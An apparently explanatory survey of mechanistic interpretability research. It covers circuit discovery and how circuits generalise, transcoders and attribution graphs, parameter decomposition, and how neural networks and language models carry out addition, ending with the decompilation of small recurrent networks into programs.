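Because all the gates train together, the method can account for how edges interact. It recovered the circuits of two compiled programs perfectly. On a version of the name-completion task with 30 sentence templates, it found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at the same faithfulness. In CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model, about 0.04 per cent of the edges were enough to match the full model's performance on simple Boolean expressions. That is still roughly 1,500 edges, and the method does not show what any of them carries.

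### How far a circuit extends beyond its prompts

A circuit is found using a particular set of prompts and may not describe what the network does on others. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for such a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways.

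Length and position cause a similar problem. Most methods give a connection one score for the whole prompt, although a head may do different things at different positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) scores positions separately and handles prompts of different lengths with a schema, which marks stretches of text that play the same role. The schema can match the second name in one sentence with the second name in another, even if one is the fifth token and the other is the ninth. The resulting circuit still covers only inputs that fit the schema. A circuit found on lists of three items can't show whether the network has one procedure that works on lists of any length or a separate procedure for each of the three items.

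Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how well a circuit found on one variant of a task works on another. Their score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model's behaviour and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component corrupted. One task gives a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what is in a given box. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

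A high score doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and extracted a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits extracted from each task separately performed poorly on the other task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits, so interpreting it as a single algorithm would have conflated two.

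But circuits can also look different when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data (their frequency band). The circuits had different edges, yet each worked about as well on the other frequency bands as on its own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. The team also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

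These results conflict less than they seem. Wu and colleagues found little overlap between circuits, but that is weak evidence of two mechanisms, because the search may have picked different edges from a redundant set. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was only slightly higher for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) than for pairs that failed both ways (0.45). The failures to transfer are stronger evidence of two mechanisms. How strictly the experimenter tests a circuit also matters. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected edge, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

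### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A graph whose nodes are whole feed-forward layers is too coarse for reading an algorithm, since one layer takes part in many computations. Splitting the layer into neurons may not help if a feature is spread across a great many of them, each with its own nonlinearity. To get around this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024. A transcoder is a wider layer, trained to produce the same output as the original layer from the same input while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers then study the transcoder's units in place of the original neurons. (If neurons are as clean as some of the 2026 work suggests, this detour may be less necessary than it once seemed.)

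*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces a model's computation on one prompt at a time. The method replaces the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose units read from one layer and can write to all later ones. It then holds the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values on that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one unit on another linear. If an early unit has activation 2 and its connection to a later unit has strength 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the later unit's input. An attribution graph records these contributions, from the prompt's tokens through the active units to the scores of possible next tokens. Researchers can check a graph by changing a unit's activation and seeing whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

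The transcoder never matches the original layers exactly. Suppose a layer's output along some direction is 5 and the transcoder produces 4. A full replacement model passes on the 4, and errors like this accumulate through the layers. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that a local replacement model adds the missing 1 back in. The graph represents this 1 as an error node, which can affect later units but has no incoming edges. The local replacement model's output on this prompt therefore matches the original model's, but the graph doesn't show how the network computed the missing 1 or what the error would be on another prompt. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that such black boxes undermine the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits.

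Holding the attention patterns fixed also means that the graph can show that a head moved information from one word to another, but not why it attended to that word. For an algorithm such as copying, choosing where to attend is a large part of the computation.

The transcoder may also find a shortcut that the network doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small logic network with a known structure. If a network computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next, a cross-layer unit that detects A can write both B and C directly. The penalty on active units, which is meant to make the transcoder readable, favors this shortcut because it uses one active unit instead of two. The outputs are the same, but an experimenter who trusted the graph would expect changing B to leave C unchanged, when in the real network C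 would change.

### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into pieces, so it doesn't need a substitute layer. Apollo Research published the first version in January 2025. Lee Sharkey, one of its developers, explained its three aims in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. The pieces should be faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights. They should be minimal, so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. And each piece should be simple, containing as little computational machinery as possible. Without the last aim, the whole network could count as a single piece, which would be both faithful and minimal.

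Simplicity here means low rank. A rank-one matrix has the form $u v^\top$. It takes the dot product of its input with $v$, which measures how much of the direction $v$ is in the input, and outputs $u$ multiplied by that number. With $v = (1, -1)$ and $u = (2, 1)$, the input (5, 3) gives a dot product of 5 − 3 = 2, so the output is (4, 2). Such a matrix responds to only one direction in its input, and its output always lies along $u$, which makes it a plausible unit for a person to understand.

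The three aims still permit a solution that is only a lookup table. It would have a separate piece for each training example, reproducing the right output on that example alone, and one leftover piece to make the sum come out right. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) excludes this solution with a stricter form of faithfulness. The network should give the same output whether all, some or none of the pieces unnecessary for an input are present. In the lookup table, switching one extra piece back on would make the output wrong. A helper network predicts which pieces are needed for each token, and training checks the prediction by weakening the others, both at random and in the most damaging combination an adversarial optimiser can find.

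The team, mostly from the interpretability company Goodfire and a research programme called MATS, applied this method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces available, with about 205 active at each token on average. When the team varied the number of available pieces eightfold in further runs, the number used hardly changed, whereas transcoders used nearly all the units available to them. This is some evidence that the count reflects the network and not the experimenter's settings.

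#### One algorithm across several heads

The decomposition separated attention algorithms that don't respect the boundaries between heads. Each head's match score turns into a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query weights and one from the key weights:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\; \big(u_c^\top R_{i-j}\, u'_{c'}\big)\; (v'_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The first factor measures how strongly query piece $c$ responds at position $i$, and the last measures how strongly key piece $c'$ responds at position $j$. The middle factor measures how strongly the two pieces interact. It depends on the distance between the positions because this model encodes position with a rotation, $R_{i-j}$, between the two pieces.

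In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query piece and a key piece that each extend over several heads. Both are active on nearly every token, and they interact most strongly at short distances. Most researchers would call one head in this layer the previous-token head, because it puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, but removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

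The same query piece also interacts with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary, both in the previous-token head and in other heads. The previous-token head therefore takes part in two algorithms, and a surrogate for it would have to carry out both. Each algorithm also runs across several heads, so a surrogate for previous-token copying would have to replace parts of several heads.

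Another pair of pieces links forms of "to be" and similar verbs to an earlier "it", as in "it is". The pair often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence, so a program that finds the subject of "is" would copy the pair's behavior poorly.

#### An edit without retraining

The team edited a piece in the third layer that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly ever to other colons. They replaced the direction it writes with the one that raises the score of the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. The edit would have damaged ordinary text if the piece had responded to every colon.

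Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with conventional fine-tuning, using small trained add-ons to the same weight matrix. An add-on trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more in the rest of the text, and one trained on 947 examples did better than the edit in both places. They say they cherry-picked the task because the model had several pieces that dealt only with emoticons. The edit shows that they understood what the piece they edited reads and writes, which is more than one learns from fine-tuning, but it is a single favourable case.

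#### How much the pieces explain

The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.94 with only the pieces that the helper network marked as needed, a level the original had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The adversary revealed a bigger gap by searching for pieces that were supposedly safe to remove. It raised the KL divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps and to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, because an adversary can exploit random interference that has little to do with normal operation, but they admit that theirs should withstand more than it does.

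Their adversary also casts doubt on the small circuits that other methods find. On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An ordinary search reduced the computation to six pieces, which formed two pathways. One carried the information that a princess is female, and the other used the verb to predict a pronoun. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. A circuit that outperforms the model it came from should raise suspicion, and when the adversary chose which of the remaining pieces to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces could not suppress the pathways that favour other words. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, and the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the published work on finding subnetworks has the same weakness.

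### Looking for fingerprints

Tools for reverse-engineering compiled programs compare the file with signatures of common library functions, so they can label a routine for copying text before anyone reads it. A similar scanner for neural networks would compare their parts with a catalogue of known algorithms.

Some networks do contain recurring parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work that found similar circuits for completing names in Pythia models of different sizes, and heads that produce the next item in a series, such as the next number or month, in several families of model. The trouble is that the same algorithm can have very different weights. If $R$ is any rotation, then replacing $W_Q$ with $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $RW_K$ changes almost every number in both matrices but leaves the basic attention formula with the same result:

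$$(R W_Q x_i) \cdot (R W_K x_j) = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

Matching weights directly, as one matches bytes, will fail in most cases because two separately trained networks may use different directions in the residual stream for the same information. A scanner could compare the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which doesn't change when the same rotation is applied to a head's queries and keys, but the product still depends on those residual stream directions.

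Behaviour is easier to match, and Bushnaq and colleagues used it to locate their previous-token head. They fed the model random tokens and averaged how much attention each head paid to the token before. One could run this simple test on every head of a large model. But it picks out whole heads, so on its own it would have missed both the second algorithm in the previous-token head and the parts of the first that lie in neighbouring heads.

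Congruity, the method in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, is the closest attempt at a more general test. It estimates whether two networks use the same algorithm without needing a description of the algorithm. For each network, it creates variants by altering components that don't affect the behaviour. It then checks whether each variant's internal activity is closer to its own original's or to the other network's, allowing for any linear transformation between them. If the two networks use the same algorithm, a variant should be closer to the other network about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If every variant is closer to its own original, the score is 0.

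In the test case, networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six solutions in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Four solutions sorted the list first, and two counted. For each solution, they produced 100 networks with different weights and architectures, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined sorting with counting averaged 0.01, so the score also detected partial similarity between solutions. The researchers then compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models on the name-completion task. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other. Mixed pairs averaged 0.13, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits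 in the two families.

An analyst who already has a sorting network could therefore use congruity to judge that a new network probably sorts. Congruity compares networks on a task that both perform, and does not search a large model for a sorting routine inside it. To make the language-model variants, the researchers also relied on earlier studies to know which components lay outside the circuit, whereas a scanner would have to work before anyone had found the circuit.

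## Learned arithmetic: one task, several algorithms

Small networks trained on the same sums reach the same answers by different methods, so a catalogue of known algorithms would need more than one entry for addition. Some language models may not use any single method. Arithmetic makes this easy to study because the right answers are known and only the network's method is in question.

### Adding by rotation

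The best understood case is addition modulo a prime P, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by P. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong. It became almost perfect on the pairs left out of training only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

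The network's method treats numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$ and the frequency k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, so it has to combine the angles through trigonometric identities:

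$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For every possible answer c, the final weights then compute

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

Since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers for each c, this is a weighted sum. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network computes this sum at several frequencies and adds the results to get the score for c.

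Take 3 + 5 modulo 7. At frequency 1 each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the second gives (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is where 1 sits on the circle. The scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
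| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

At frequency 1 alone, 0 and 2 score close to the right answer. At the other frequencies, different wrong answers score close to it, so no wrong answer scores well at every frequency. Using several frequencies matters more for a larger prime. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers 0.9985.

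Nanda and colleagues found this pattern throughout the network. They split the first weight matrix into waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size. Later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores could be approximated using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, leaving a residue of under 0.55 per cent. Along each of these directions, a single term in a + b accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the neurons' activity.

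Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. When the team deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. They also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with short trigonometric formulas, each using one frequency. The loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy stayed the same. This is close to running the recovered algorithm in the network's place, although the team fitted the formulas' coefficients to each neuron.

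The network learned the algorithm before its answers to new pairs improved. Nanda and colleagues tracked the algorithm through training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies. The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes and built the Fourier method over the next 8,000. Its answers to new pairs improved suddenly only after that, as it lost the memorised solution. Anyone testing just the answers at pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

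*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, and supports the finding by intervening on the weights.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock, and they found that a small change to the network can produce a different method. They trained two networks to add modulo 59. The first was a standard one-layer transformer. In the second, they fixed the attention so that every position always received the same weight. Both networks learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles.

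The clock algorithm has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention makes this easy because a weight computed from one token multiplies a value taken from another. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two vectors before they reach the neurons, so it works with the midpoint between the two points on the circle.

The midpoint of the two inputs' points on the circle is enough to determine the answer. The pairs that add to 1 modulo 7 are 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6. At frequency 1, their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre of the circle, at distances of 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 from the centre. Every other answer has its own line, and the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza. Midpoints on the same line can fall on opposite sides of the centre, so the network needs to ignore the sign of their position along the line. Two ReLU neurons can do that,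 because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The two methods give slightly different scores:

$$\text{clock:}\quad \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 4 + 4 and 2 + 6. The pizza algorithm also gives it a score of 1 for 4 + 4, but only 0.22 for 2 + 6, because the midpoint between 2 and 6 is close to the centre, where the slices are thin.

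Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. The score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, but not in the standard transformer. They also checked whether slightly changing either input's vector had the same effect on the scores, as it should if the network begins by adding the vectors. The similarity was 99 per cent with fixed attention and 33 per cent with standard attention. They then kept one circle at a time and compared the scores with both formulas. For the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

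Keeping only one circle also exposed the pizza algorithm's weakness. The accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero for some values of a − b. With three circles it rose to 91.4 per cent, because pairs near the centre of one circle are usually further out on another. The standard transformer needed only three circles to answer every pair correctly.

The team then trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and standard. Networks tended to use the clock rather than the pizza as their attention got closer to standard, and wider networks had to be closer to standard before the clock took over. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

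Most networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged their numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The cut-off for counting as circular was strict, so some of the rest may have been partly circular. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisting curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. The Fourier method is therefore the best explained solution to modular addition, but it may not be the one networks usually learn.

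Whether the clock and the pizza count as different algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. Both put numbers on circles and recover the angle of a + b, but by different computations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits, while noting that earlier studies found different circuits and very different numbers of frequencies in networks with and without attention. A surrogate consisting of the line `(a + b) % 59` would reproduce the answers of both networks. A surrogate that also had to reproduce the scores would need the extra factor for the pizza network only.

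### Unexpected ways to add absolute values

The pizza algorithm was unexpected, and a top-down search with only the clock algorithm as a candidate would have missed it. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (Liao, Liu and Tegmark, 2023) reports the same problem on an even simpler task, adding up the absolute values of 16 numbers. The researchers used a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, and penalised it for complicated weights. The resulting networks had 48 neurons and used three algorithms, only one of which the researchers had expected.

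The expected algorithm sums the inputs' absolute values, using two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative values. For the inputs 3, −2 and 1, it computes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

The most common algorithm, which the team named the pudding, uses the identity |x| = 2 ReLU(x) − x. It doubles the sum of the positive inputs and subtracts the sum of all the inputs. The same inputs give 2(3 + 1) − (3 − 2 + 1) = 8 − 2 = 6. One extra neuron handles the subtraction for all the inputs, so 16 inputs need 17 neurons instead of 32.

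The third solution is only approximate. The sum of absolute values is a bowl-shaped function, and adding up many neurons that point in random directions also produces a bowl shape. This solution always appeared first in training, and many networks later switched to one of the other two.

All three are easy to understand once someone has pointed them out, but the hypernetwork was built to favour simple weights. When Liao and colleagues trained the same kind of network normally, it had a lower loss but was much harder to read. They hypothesise that it used a messy version of the pudding algorithm, with several neurons of different signs and strengths for each input. A network may therefore contain a recognisable algorithm even if none of the algorithm's parts match the textbook version.

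### Numbers as helices in language models

Language models learn addition alongside many other tasks, and their training isn't limited to addition modulo a single prime. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77 and 98 per cent of them right.

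In each model, Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe a number's representation with nine coordinates. One grows steadily with the number, and the other eight give its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a helix. Numbers that are hard to tell apart on one circle can be easier to tell apart on another. On the circle of period 10, 95 is well separated from 94 but shares a point with 85. On the circle of period 100, 95 is well separated from 85 but only 3.6 degrees from 94.

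To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed one number in a sum and then pasted in a representation of the original number. Pasting in the real activations raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Using only the nine helix coordinates raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions along which the activations vary most and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. As a control, a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

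Kantamneni and Tegmark also outlined the order of the steps in GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert that into scores for the possible answers. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to get 80 per cent of the sums right. When the researchers replaced the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

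They conclude that the models use the clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and note that Nanda and colleagues could not either. The clock and the pizza differ in exactly that step. There is strong evidence that the models represent a, b and a + b as circles, but much weaker evidence that they multiply coordinates as the clock requires.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

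Researchers at Anthropic studied the same question in 2025 using attribution graphs, starting from the model's active features without assuming circles. On the prompt 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths. One path added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum of about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5, and the two results together point to 95.

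The last-digit path includes features that act as entries in a memorised addition table, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This intermediate step is necessary because a single unit cannot directly detect a particular sum, such as exactly 5. A unit's input is the sum of one contribution from each number. If a unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those two pairs receive the same contributions in total.

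The team tested the graph by reversing the activity of groups of features. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9, and left the rough path unaffected. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

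The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year 1995, because the model was in effect adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models have no general procedure for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, chiefly Llama3-8B. They found a circuit of attention heads and feed-forward layers that accounted for 96 per cent of Llama3-8B's performance on problems it answered correctly. About 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough to keep that figure high.

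Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One neuron active on 226 − 68 responds to any subtraction whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules concern whether a number is even, or the result's remainder after division by a small number. The model needs several rules together to get the answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those ending in 8. Then all three raise the score of 158, while only two raise the score of 148 or 168.

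Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule, counting a neuron as a match if its behaviour overlapped enough with the rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that the rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to a sum reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random from rules that did not apply. The rules emerged gradually as Pythia-6.9B trained, and there was no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

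The definition of a rule is the weakest part of this account. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories on them. The result may also depend on how a model tokenizes numbers. All four models take 226 as a single token, so their input doesn't contain the separate digits that schoolchildren use when they carry.

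Small transformers that receive numbers as separate digits can learn something closer to the school method. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer processed the digits in parallel, used different algorithms for different positions, and failed on a rare kind of sum. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer with 99.9999 per cent accuracy and a separate circuit for each difficult case, such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry runs through every digit. Its algorithm is still a set of cases that share intermediate results, but the researchers could list the cases and check that none was missing.

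### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how numbers are represented, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to one point on the circle of period 10 will look like a rule about last digits, and one that responds to one point on the circle of period 100 will look like a rule about a range. Haiku's exact and rough paths correspond fairly well to the small and large circles, but some of its important features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, have no natural description in terms of circles.

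The disagreement is over whether one short description covers all the rules. Researchers can describe any computation as a collection of small rules if they use enough of them, and someone who classified the modulo-113 network's neurons one at a time could have described that network the same way. The network's method counts as an algorithm because one formula predicted what the neurons responded to and how they affected the scores, and because replacing the neurons with the formula barely hurt performance. In GPT-J, the equivalent replacement lost about a quarter of the performance.

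Llama3-8B gets some sums wrong, but that doesn't settle whether it uses a genuine algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues point out that such an algorithm should work on every sum. But they traced the failures to rules that applied and gave the right answer slightly too little support, and a clock algorithm with noisy angles would fail in a similar way.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report evidence for a more compact mechanism in one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and could have rotated around that circle with a period of 12. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's total, that the model uses for numbers, months and days alike. These neurons divide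 into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8. The model computes the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10 in parallel, getting 0, 4 and 4. The researchers could change the month in the model's answer by moving the result around all the circles at once, but they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size. They call the evidence compelling but incomplete.

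The model reuses these 28 neurons across tasks in one layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues analysed 3,200 neurons for a single operation across 16 layers. The two counts are compatible, since a small shared mechanism could exist alongside many narrower rules.

### What there would be to replace

A programmer who knows which components take part in a sum still doesn't know what code to write. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) starts from an established circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, but the researchers had to work out each component's role through further interventions. They deliberately kept four components that the model doesn't need in their test set of ten, including two attention heads whose outputs look important when read directly as token scores.

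In the modulo-113 network, a programmer could replace the entire computation with `(a + b) % 113`. No such function is available for a bundle of partial rules, whose neurons are spread over many layers and each shift the scores a little. In Llama3-8B, around 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation are used only for that operation, so the rest have other uses too. A programmer could write out the rules one by one, but this would produce a list of thousands of small adjustments, with no guarantee that it was complete. An exact calculator connected to the model would give better answers, but it would not reproduce the model's own computation or its mistakes. Removing the old neurons might also make the model worse at other tasks that use them, such as dating journal articles.

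The shared mechanism in layer 18 is a more promising target because it is simple to write as code. For each period, the code would add the two positions and take the remainder. A surrogate would still have to read its inputs from the model's circles and write its results back at the right strength. The researchers had to exaggerate the circles greatly to change an answer, which suggests that other components also carry information about the sum. Replacing the 28 neurons would leave those components in place.

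## Turning whole small networks into programs

In a large language model, the neurons used for addition are also used for other tasks. A small network trained on a single task has nothing else to compute, so researchers can try to turn all of it into code. The goal of this decompilation is a program that a person can follow and that still behaves as the network does. Writing out the network's multiplications and additions isn't enough, because the result would be as hard to read as the weights.

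### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a network on examples of a task's inputs and outputs, then writes a Python function that does what the network has learned, without anyone having to inspect the network.

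A recurrent network's only memory of the list it is reading is the hidden state, a short vector that it updates after each element:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current element, $y_i$ is the output, and $f$ and $g$ are small feed-forward networks. To add two binary numbers, the network receives one digit of each number at every step, starting with the least significant, and outputs the matching digit of the sum.

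MIPS begins by looking for the smallest network that can do the task. It trains five networks of a given size from different random weights and moves to a larger size if none of them gets every test example right. Once a network succeeds, MIPS goes back to check the sizes it skipped. The smallest network it found for repeating the element from k steps earlier had k + 1 hidden numbers, just enough to store the current element and the k before it. The smallest it found for binary addition had two.

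Even the smallest network usually has weights that look random, because countless sets of weights give the same outputs, as with rotated queries and keys. MIPS therefore converts the network to a standard version in which the hidden variables affect each other as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Michaud and colleagues tested this clean-up on a network that adds up the last five numbers. The program extracted without it has five variables linked by equations full of constants such as 190 and 480. After the clean-up, the five variables form a queue in which each new number enters at one end and the others move along one place, and the output is their total.

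The hidden state can still take any value, whereas the program needs exact ones. When the researchers plotted 10,000 hidden states from the addition network, the points fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS interprets as two bits. Four is the right number. At each step there are three bits to add, one from each number and one carried over, so the total is between 0 and 3:

| Total | Digit to write | Carry |
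|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

There are 24 ways to assign the four pairs of bits to the four clusters. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. This choice is harmless because the 24 versions only rename the states of one machine, although preferring the shortest explanation did little to decide between explanations of the XOR networks.

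If the hidden states form a regular grid instead, MIPS treats them as integers and works out the spacing. For example, the gaps between the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 turns the values into 1, 2, 4 and 5.

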